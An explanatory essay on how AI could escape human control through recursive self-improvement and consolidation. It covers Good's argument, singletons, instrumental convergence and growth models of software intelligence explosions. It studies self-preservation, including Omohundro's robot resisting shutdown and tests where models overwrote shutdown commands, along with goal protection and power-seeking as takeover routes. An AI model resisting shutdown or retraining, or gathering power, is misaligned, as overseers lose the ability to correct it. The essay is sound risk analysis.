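# How AI Systems Could Escape Human Control by Improving Themselves and Combining with Other Systems

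## The scenario and the ideas behind it

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work that produces more capable AI, whether a system changes itself or builds a new one. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have worried that this process could run away from the people who started it. The scenario they have in mind rests on four claims:

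1. AI speeds up AI research, so that each system helps to build a better one.
2. Capability and computing power gather in one system, or in one alliance of systems.
3. Those systems have aims that conflict with what people want, and they escape correction.
4. Their lead becomes lasting control.

The scenario can fail at any step. Research might speed up for a while and then run short of chips or ideas. Fast progress might leave several rival systems with none dominant. The leading systems might behave well, or be easy to switch off if they don't. A system that escapes correction for a month might still lose the contest that follows.

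The chance of the whole scenario is the chance that the first claim is true, times the chance that the second is true if the first is, and so on through all four. Someone who puts each of these chances at 50% gets about 6% for the whole scenario, while someone who puts each at 90% gets about 66%. These figures are only examples, but they help explain how people who agree on most of the argument can reach such different estimates.

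The four claims aren't independent, though. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives reasons to think that rapid self-improvement would make the later claims more likely. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. It would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind. It could also let a single AI with bad aims corrupt every system that came after it.

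### Training, copying and running a model

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions. A network can, for example, take in text and predict the next word by multiplying and adding an enormous quantity of numbers, called its *weights*. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network some text, measures how far off its prediction was, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this across trillions of words. In later stages, developers reward the model for answers that people rate highly or for work that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests. Developers don't write the finished weights by hand, and nobody can yet read them well enough to be sure what aims, if any, the training has produced.

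Once training ends, the model is a file of weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. The file is easy to copy, and each copy has every ability of the original. Running a copy is harder because it ties up specialised chips, but anyone who has the weights and enough chips can do it. Training and running a model both use *compute*, the general word for computing power, which people count in chips or in operations performed.

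A laboratory may spend months training an AI system that does research, but it can then run thousands of copies as soon as it has enough chips.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the idea its standard form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capability grow much faster than before.

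Good was hopeful about such a machine, and the paper's abstract begins by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. But he attached a condition, which Scribner (2026) quotes in *What "RSI" means*. The machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Five years later Good sounded less comfortable. In a passage reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, he doubted that people could rely on cutting the power, because the machine could recommend who should operate it, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

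The weak point in the 1965 argument is the word "unquestionably". A machine that designs better machines sets off an intelligence explosion only if each gain in ability leads to a comparable gain in the next design. If each step is harder than the last, the process might slow to a stop.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If the number is below one, the reaction dies away. In the first working pile, in Chicago in 1942, it was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. In a bomb it may be above two. The corresponding outcomes for AI are a "fizzle", in which returns shrink so fast that little happens; a "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole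 economy and people have some chance to react; and an explosion, in which one system reinvests its gains too quickly for anyone to respond. Yudkowsky offered the comparison as an illustration rather than as evidence, and it doesn't settle which outcome to expect.

Yudkowsky had earlier been much more definite. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a summary of a post from December 2008, says that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or explode when applied to itself, and that progress at roughly a human pace is very unlikely. That prediction looks wrong so far, or at least premature. Scribner reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI was leading about 26% of the company's research and development. Progress had neither flatlined nor exploded by then. A defender of the 2008 claim could answer that people were still directing much of the work, so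 the claim had not yet been tested.

Ideas about how AI would improve itself have also changed. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a program that, as LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes it, starts with little intelligence and recursively rewrites its own source code without human help. Current work in laboratories looks more like ordinary research, with AI systems writing code and running experiments that go into training a new network. That network is a *successor*, a later AI system that an earlier one helped to design or train. The *generation time* is how long it takes to get from one system to the better one it helps build. It matters because a large improvement every two years and a small one every week are very different processes, even if they add up to the same gain. A *software intelligence explosion* is the special case in which better algorithms alone drive the growth while the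 stock of chips stays fixed. Economists and AI researchers have only recently begun to argue over the equations used to judge whether growth of either kind could keep accelerating.

People also use "recursive self-improvement" more and less strictly, so two people can agree on every fact about today's laboratories and still disagree about whether it has begun. Ord counts everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and this broad sense is more useful for following the process from its beginnings. Scribner reserves the term for AI that builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, say that in the "strong" form a system must improve its own capacity to improve, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly done so.

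### From many systems to one

Good's argument leaves open how many AI systems would end up dominant. *Consolidation* is the process by which many AI systems, or the resources they run on, come under one system's control or come to serve one set of aims. It could happen through *absorption*, in which one AI system takes over another's abilities, weights or compute without the other's agreement, for instance by stealing the file that holds its weights. It could also happen through a *merger*, in which two or more systems agree to act on combined aims, perhaps by building a joint successor. The idea of a joint successor is associated with the computer engineer Wei Dai and is part of the plot of the written scenario *AI 2027*.

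Consolidation might lead to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, specifies that the holder must have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. This condition is very hard to meet, and an AI could cause a catastrophe without meeting it. For example, it could kill a large part of humanity and be destroyed in the process.

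The other term is *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. A singleton need not be an AI or be bad. A democratic world republic could be one, and it might end arms races that separate states cannot stop. The danger is that if a singleton goes wrong, nobody is left to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, as other states can when a single state goes wrong.

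Bostrom allows that a singleton could also consist of many separate individuals, if they all came to hold fundamentally the same values. A million copies of one model, all with the same aims, might then qualify even if none of them gave orders to the rest.

### Why almost any aim might favour resources and survival

A system is *misaligned* if its aims conflict with what its developers or people in general want. Many misaligned systems would be only a nuisance, because people could retrain them or turn them off. *Loss of control* is the state in which people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down AI systems that act against them. The scenario requires an explanation of why a misaligned system would push toward that state, since nobody would deliberately build a machine to seek power.

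Yudkowsky points out that his nuclear pile is a poor guide here, because uranium bricks do not push the control rod back out. A system with goals might resist control in this way. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, explains why with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve that goal, and the argument does not require it to fear death or dislike anyone. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so any plan that ends with the robot switched off scores very badly, and it acts to prevent that. More energy and more machines would let it do better, so plans that obtain them score well, even if they hurt people. A more efficient algorithm would help it in every later game. A change to its goal would lead it to spend its future on something other than chess, so it protects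 the goal too.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into two general claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so a very clever system need not be kind or wise. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. *Power-seeking* is a common umbrella term for these, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it that way. Even a modest goal can lead to power-seeking. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it had made 32 good ones, as long as it had no better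 use for those resources.

A program that can make exact copies of itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, and Bostrom suggests that preserving its goals may matter more than survival. Such a system might readily accept deletion if a successor would pursue the same goals, and it might resist retraining more strongly than it resists being switched off.

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes that an AI has a goal extending some way into the future. Gathering resources, he says, makes sense only when they are worth the effort. He also admits that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands, which is a problem for a scenario where several AI systems deal with one another.

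### The objection that trained models need not have such aims

The chess robot has one goal and pursues it without limit. Models that come out of training may be nothing like that. Training rewards behaviour on tasks, and most tasks have an end. A model could learn a collection of habits, aims that stop when the task does, or a stable tendency to let people interrupt it. Survival would still be useful for many of its aims, but resisting shutdown also has drawbacks, and the model may care about other things more.

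Philosophers have recently pressed this point. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that instrumental convergence does not support the fear of catastrophic resistance to shutdown without substantial further assumptions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds a similar gap in a mathematical version of the argument by Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states, and shutdown is a state it cannot leave. Because shutdown closes off every other option, the best strategies tend to avoid it when averaged across many possible goals. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also gather resources at everyone else's expense, but the result does not show this and they give no extended argument for it. An agent might avoid shutdown in many ways that leave humanity in charge of its own affairs.

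There is some experimental evidence, but it is hard to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which models working through a series of maths problems were told to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. This might be a first sign of the behaviour that Omohundro predicted, or the models might have kept going because training had rewarded them for finishing problems. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that in tests by Palisade, a research group, rates of resistance differed between developers' models, and infers that the behaviour comes from particular training choices rather than from language models as such. If that is right, developers can probably remove the behaviour through training, but they can also introduce it by accident.

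Bostrom and Omohundro make a good case that if training produces a system with open-ended, long-range aims, and nothing else it has learned outweighs them, the system will have reasons to gather resources and resist correction, whatever those aims are. Finding out whether training does produce such systems requires evidence from actual models, which thought experiments like Omohundro's chess robot can't provide.

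### Two neighbouring scenarios

Misalignment separates this scenario from two others often confused with it. In the first, a government, a company or a small group uses obedient AI to seize power. In the second, people gradually hand over decisions because machines make them faster or more cheaply, until they can no longer take those decisions back, even though no AI planned this. Takahashi's "ecosystem" scenario is close to the second. No single system dominates, but human life depends so heavily on a web of AI agents that nobody can shut it down, much as nobody could now shut down the power grid.

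## The mathematics of AI that improves AI

Good assumed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Whether this happens depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, but each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more research to find.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI systems, which together write two papers a month. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. The three doublings then last 2 months,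 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows.

Suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs three papers and lasts a month and a half, the third lasts a little over a month, and progress keeps speeding up. Research gets harder in both versions, but each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for a doubling grows by less than a factor of two each time.

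### The growth equation

Economists already had an equation for this kind of process. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how technology grows in an economy, and several recent models of self-improving AI start from it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a given set of chips can do. Let L be research labour, counted in researchers. Then the speed at which A improves is

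dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L^λ means L raised to the power λ. The number δ (delta) just sets the overall pace.

The number λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The speedup is usually smaller, because some researchers repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast.

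The number β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.4, each time A doubles, the same group of researchers produces a growth rate 24% lower than before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an example of an easy gain that AI developers have already used up and can't discover again, which is improving models by removing duplicated text from the training data.

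If the number of human researchers stays fixed, this growth rate can only fall. Technology had nevertheless grown at a steady rate, which Jones attributed to the growing number of researchers.

AI could supply those extra researchers. If AI does all of the research, the amount of labour is the amount of compute, C, times the efficiency of the software that runs on it:

L = C × A

Doubling the number of chips doubles the number of AI researchers, and so does doubling the efficiency of the software. Putting C × A in place of L gives

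growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Suppose the stock of chips stays fixed. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate of A rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A rises. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate.

Extra chips would speed up growth in all three cases but wouldn't change which case applies. With λ at 0.6, a company that doubled its chips would grow about 1.5 times as fast from then on. Whether that rate then rose or fell would still depend on λ and β.

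### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency, A, takes 6 months. After that doubling, the growth rate is 2^(λ−β) times what it was, so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, that factor is 0.87, and the second doubling takes about 5.2 months. If the two values are swapped, the factor is 1.15, and the second doubling takes about 6.9 months.

| Doubling | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
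|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Total | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. The accelerating case reaches that point in a little over half the time of the slowing one, and the difference grows much larger later. In the accelerating case, each run of five doublings takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 23 months, the second under 12 and the third under 6. Even infinitely many runs would take only about 46 months in total, so according to the equation, efficiency becomes infinite a little before the end of the fourth year.

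Mathematicians call this a singularity. On a graph it is a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never crosses. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real AI system would reach one. A well-known example shows why such curves shouldn't be taken literally. As *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this shape to two millennia of world population in 1960, and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed without the population becoming infinite.

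A curve like this can still be useful if it fits a long stretch of the real process before other factors take over. Exponential growth describes the early stages of many things well, even though none of them grows forever.

### Measuring the returns to research

Using the equation requires a rough estimate of λ/β, which can be made today, before AI does all of the research, from the past growth of human research. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that A eventually grows at a steady rate too, equal to λ/β times the growth rate of the researchers. For example, if the number of researchers doubles twice while software doubles three times, λ/β is 1.5.

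Eth and Davidson use the letter r for this ratio, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. An r above 1 means that growth would accelerate once AI took over the research. Ord uses the same letter for the total exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1+λ−β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Eth and Davidson's r is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.2. Both equal 1 when λ equals β and exceed 1 when λ is larger, so either can be used to tell whether growth would accelerate. Their values otherwise differ, so estimates of one are not comparable with estimates of the other.

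Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it was 0.8, and for the amount of data that game-playing systems need it was 1.6. For programs that solve certain logic problems it was 3.5, but these programs have little in common with today's AI. Eth and Davidson adjusted the figures upward because they leave out both the improvements that developers make after the main training run and the new abilities that better software brings. Including either one might double r, so their best guess was between 1 and 4.

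They then considered the objection that researchers made all of this past progress while their computers were rapidly getting more powerful, which let them run more and larger experiments. With fixed hardware, the same number of researchers might achieve less. This objection lowered their best guess to between about 0.5 and 2, which allows for either an explosion or a fizzle. Later estimates haven't settled the question. Tadepalli cites Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range that lies just above 1, but that figure also comes from a period of growing compute.

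A fizzle could still be fast. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts one month. With an r of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the software becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year. They guess that leading AI systems now improve by a similar amount each year, counting hardware, but this improvement would start when AI was already as good at research as people are. With an r of 3, the doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

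### How many years of progress could fit into one?

Growth might accelerate but still not go very far if software soon ran out of room to improve. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate a software intelligence explosion to estimate how much progress it would produce in a single year. The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's compute stays constant from then on.

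Davidson and Houlden's equation also includes experimental compute, since research needs chips to run experiments as well as labour to do the thinking. They give labour and experimental compute equal weight, so doubling labour alone helps less than doubling both. This in effect halves λ, because labour is now raised to the power λ × 0.5. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.75, so progress in the worked example slows instead of accelerating. Their central values keep λ at 0.6 but put β at only 0.25, which gives a ratio of 1.2.

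They reached 1.2 through a chain of adjustments, starting from Epoch's 1.4 for image recognition:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because developers can use more efficient training to make more capable models as well as cheaper ones.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
- They lowered it to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer be growing.
- They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines, each with its own easy gains to discover.
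- They lowered it to 1.2, because people and AI will have used up more of the easy ideas by 2030.

Each of these steps is a judgement, and a somewhat different judgement at any one of them could bring the answer below 1.

The simulation also includes a ceiling on how good software can get. Each doubling lowers the returns by the same amount, until they reach zero at the ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden compared AI training with human learning. They assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10,000 times as many operations as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, then guessed how much better than the brain a learning system could be. They call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

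| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left to improve, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress from one sudden doubling of research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The program ran the simulation many times, each time with values picked at random from these ranges. At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in 57% of the runs, and within four months in 41%. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in 18% of the runs, and within four months in 12%.

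A "year of progress" here means a year of AI progress at the recent rate, from software and compute combined. The simulation assumes that half of this progress came from software, so six years of software progress alone count as three years of overall progress. For scale, GPT-2, which mostly produced incoherent text, came out three years before ChatGPT.

With the median inputs, most of the compression comes from the initial jump in speed, when a huge number of AI researchers start work at once, rather than from the acceleration that follows. Software progress starts at eight times its recent pace, which Davidson and Houlden count as four years of overall progress per year. After that, each doubling is only about 3% quicker than the one before, and the returns drop below 1 when the software is a sixth of the way to its ceiling. So someone who doubts that growth would accelerate could still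 accept that three years of progress might fit into one.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI takes over the research gradually, with more generous assumptions about returns and the ceiling. The chance of three years of progress in one barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years in one rose to 32%. They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. The percentages depend on their guesses about the inputs.

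### Improvement comes in generations

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, with every small gain immediately speeding up research. In practice, developers have to train and deploy a new model before it can speed anything up. Ord found that this delay makes it much harder for an intelligence explosion to reach a vertical asymptote.

Even without a delay, growth can be faster than exponential and never reach an asymptote. Whether it reaches one depends on the total time A takes to grow to infinity, found by adding up the time taken by each small increase. If A grows at a rate of A², the total is finite, and A reaches an asymptote on a definite date. If A grows at a rate of A × log(A), the total is infinite. A then grows as a double exponential, where the exponent itself grows exponentially, but A is still finite on every date. Ord suggests this could happen if A is the number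 of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as that number grows, in proportion to its logarithm.

In continuous models, this kind of growth occupies a very narrow band between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote, but it is the normal case when improvement happens in separate steps. Ord compares the process to feedback from a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl rises in steps. AI improvement also proceeds in steps, but each may last for months. If each step takes at least, say, a month, only a finite number can fit into a finite time. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the steps become.

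An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple way this could happen. Computer speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose AI systems took over designing faster computers, and ran on the computers they designed. If the first doubling took two years, the AI researchers would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that would take six months, and the infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

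Ord proves a general theorem about this. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth generation takes, and let ΔAₙ be the improvement it brings. Then A has a vertical asymptote if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to more than any finite number.

The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the improvements add up to a finite total, A can never exceed a finite limit. If the generation times have a finite total and the improvements don't, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and A passes every finite level by then.

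Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These numbers add up to infinity, though very slowly, so there is no asymptote even if each generation multiplies A by an astronomical factor. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01, which is slightly less time, and improves A by just 1/n. This process does have an asymptote, but if the first generation took a year, the asymptote would be about a century away, and progress would be very slow for nearly all of that time. Whether a process has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it would be in its first few years.

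### What a floor on generation time does

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops can take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its instructions and tools. But these are a small part of what makes the agent good at research, and the gains would soon run out without a better underlying model. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing the next method for printing computer chips could take decades.

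Suppose each generation in the worked example doubles efficiency, with a floor of three months on the time a generation takes. The first five generations still take 6.0, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 and 3.4 months, but the sixth and every later one take exactly three. In month 46, when efficiency would reach infinity without the floor, twelve generations are complete. The software is then 4,096 times as efficient as at the start, and its efficiency is growing 16-fold a year.

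So the floor removes the asymptote, but for a long time it makes little practical difference. It delays the twelfth doubling from month 38 to month 44. The delay becomes large only for later doublings, and a million-fold improvement takes 68 months instead of 43.

Ord expects an explosion to go roughly as follows. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, generation times shrink, and growth is faster than exponential. Once generation times can't shrink further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off, perhaps because the software is near the best that the available chips or training data allow. Ord points out that it could level off far below any ultimate limit on intelligence.

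Davidson and Houlden had also considered the time it takes to train new models. In one version of their simulation, AI developers use part of each software gain to shorten training. If software otherwise had to double five times before the pace of progress doubled, it has to double six times in this version. The results hardly changed, and 57% of runs still fit three years of progress into one. But this version lets training keep getting shorter for as long as progress speeds up. If Ord is right about the floor, it overstates the speed of the later stages of an explosion, though probably not of the first year or two.

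Measurements from the first few months of an explosion also couldn't show whether it would reach an asymptote, because the theorem's conditions concern every future generation. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, there would be no asymptote, though many people would take those figures as a sign of one. Ord still thinks the length of a generation is worth tracking, and suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report it.

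Ord cautions that none of this makes rapid self-improvement safe. Even if AI made research ten times as fast with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### Efficiency and intelligence

In most of these models, A measures efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but each one is no smarter than before. Ord therefore says that the models describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and that there is still no model of an intelligence explosion itself. He thinks they may give a lower bound, because a vast workforce of AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent instead of more efficient, and presumably would if that sped up progress more.

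Modelling intelligence directly is difficult because nobody agrees on a unit for it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate as measured by Elo rating, the standard score for chess players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Measured by the odds themselves, the same programs have improved exponentially, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

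Some measures of AI ability could even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. One common measure is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would only mean that a model never failed at tasks like those in the test. The model might still be bad at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas.

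Eth and Davidson try to account for intelligence by converting it into an equivalent number of copies. If a smarter model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. Tadepalli objects to treating quality and quantity as interchangeable, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

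Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise the possibility that AI could rapidly improve at the narrow skills that speed up AI research, such as making programs run faster, without becoming much better at anything else. To defeat people, as in the catastrophe scenario, an AI system would need much broader abilities. Using an index that combines many tests of AI ability, they estimate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point gain on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though the figure has been rising.

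Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Research needs many different tasks, and being very good at some doesn't make up for being unable to do others. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks faster, but the research still has to wait for people to do the rest. Improving only capability means that the same chips supply the same amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, so Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both returns have to be above 1.

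Tadepalli's central estimate of the return is 3.45 for capability, well above 1, and 1.07 for efficiency. Because both estimates are very uncertain, he drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges that the evidence allows, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and for training new models, and it still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within any single task.

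Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of how fast AI software is becoming more efficient differ by a factor of ten.

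## What could slow an intelligence explosion

A million AI researchers might make less progress than expected if they all have to share the same chips. AI research relies largely on trial and error, and testing a new way to train models usually requires training one, which takes compute. Even if AI systems planned every experiment perfectly and wrote the code in seconds, they would still have to wait for chips. And because ideas get harder to find, the same chips would yield fewer of them over time.

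### A ceiling on speed

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another, called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. K and L both start at 1, so Y does too. The weight given to compute is α (alpha), and ρ (rho) sets how well labour can substitute for compute. If ρ is below zero, adding labour cannot raise the pace above a certain limit.

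To see why, suppose the two inputs have equal weight, K stays at 1, and ρ is −1. Then L^ρ is 1/L, which is 0.1 with ten times the labour and 0.001 with a thousand times the labour. As labour grows, this term approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−1), which is 2. Even infinitely many AI researchers would therefore only double the pace. For any negative ρ, the ceiling at equal weights is 2^(1/|ρ|), where |ρ| is ρ without its minus sign.

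| ρ | Pace with 10× labour | With 1,000× | With 1,000,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation used the case in the bottom row. Estimates from other parts of the economy allow less acceleration. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson puts their range of ρ at −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed of software improvement at between about 2 and 100 times today's. Critics at Epoch AI had pointed to a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now.

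A ceiling of 32 would still allow rapid progress. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months, unlimited AI labour arrives overnight, and β, the drag from ideas getting harder to find, is 0.25. Software would then become a thousand times as efficient in under five months with a ceiling of 32, compared with about three years with a ceiling of 4. Progress slows throughout in both cases, so neither counts as an explosion, but that distinction might not matter to people living through the five-month case.

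### Is the ceiling high or low?

Davidson thinks the figures from other industries are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, but AI systems doing research could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their level of the field were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times faster.

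Industries also adapt. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't do much with them at first, but over the years it reorganises around them. Long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Even if the number of chips is fixed, the number of experiments can grow. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and these need more compute as the models grow. Davidson replies that software progress should then have slowed over the past decade, but it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell.

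One problem with that reply is that many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, as people who train frontier models have reported. Another is that the growth in training runs may itself have produced much of the measured progress. If so, we can't infer from the past decade what happens when that growth stops.

Davidson's remaining argument is that a low ceiling is hard to believe. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a company could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise all its software. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgement about a workforce nobody has seen, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. He also says that the exact value within his range matters little early on. That's fair at ten times the labour, where the two ends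 of the range give a pace of 2.8 and 3.2, but at a thousand times the labour they differ by a factor of three.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well chips and researchers substitute for each other in AI research itself. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024, so they used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how far each company shifted from people to chips as the prices changed. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ), at 2.58. Any value above 1 would mean that a fixed supply of chips puts no ceiling on research progress.

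Then they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Chips got cheaper, but models grew so quickly that each experiment got more expensive, and companies spent more on experiments anyway. σ was about zero by this measure, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

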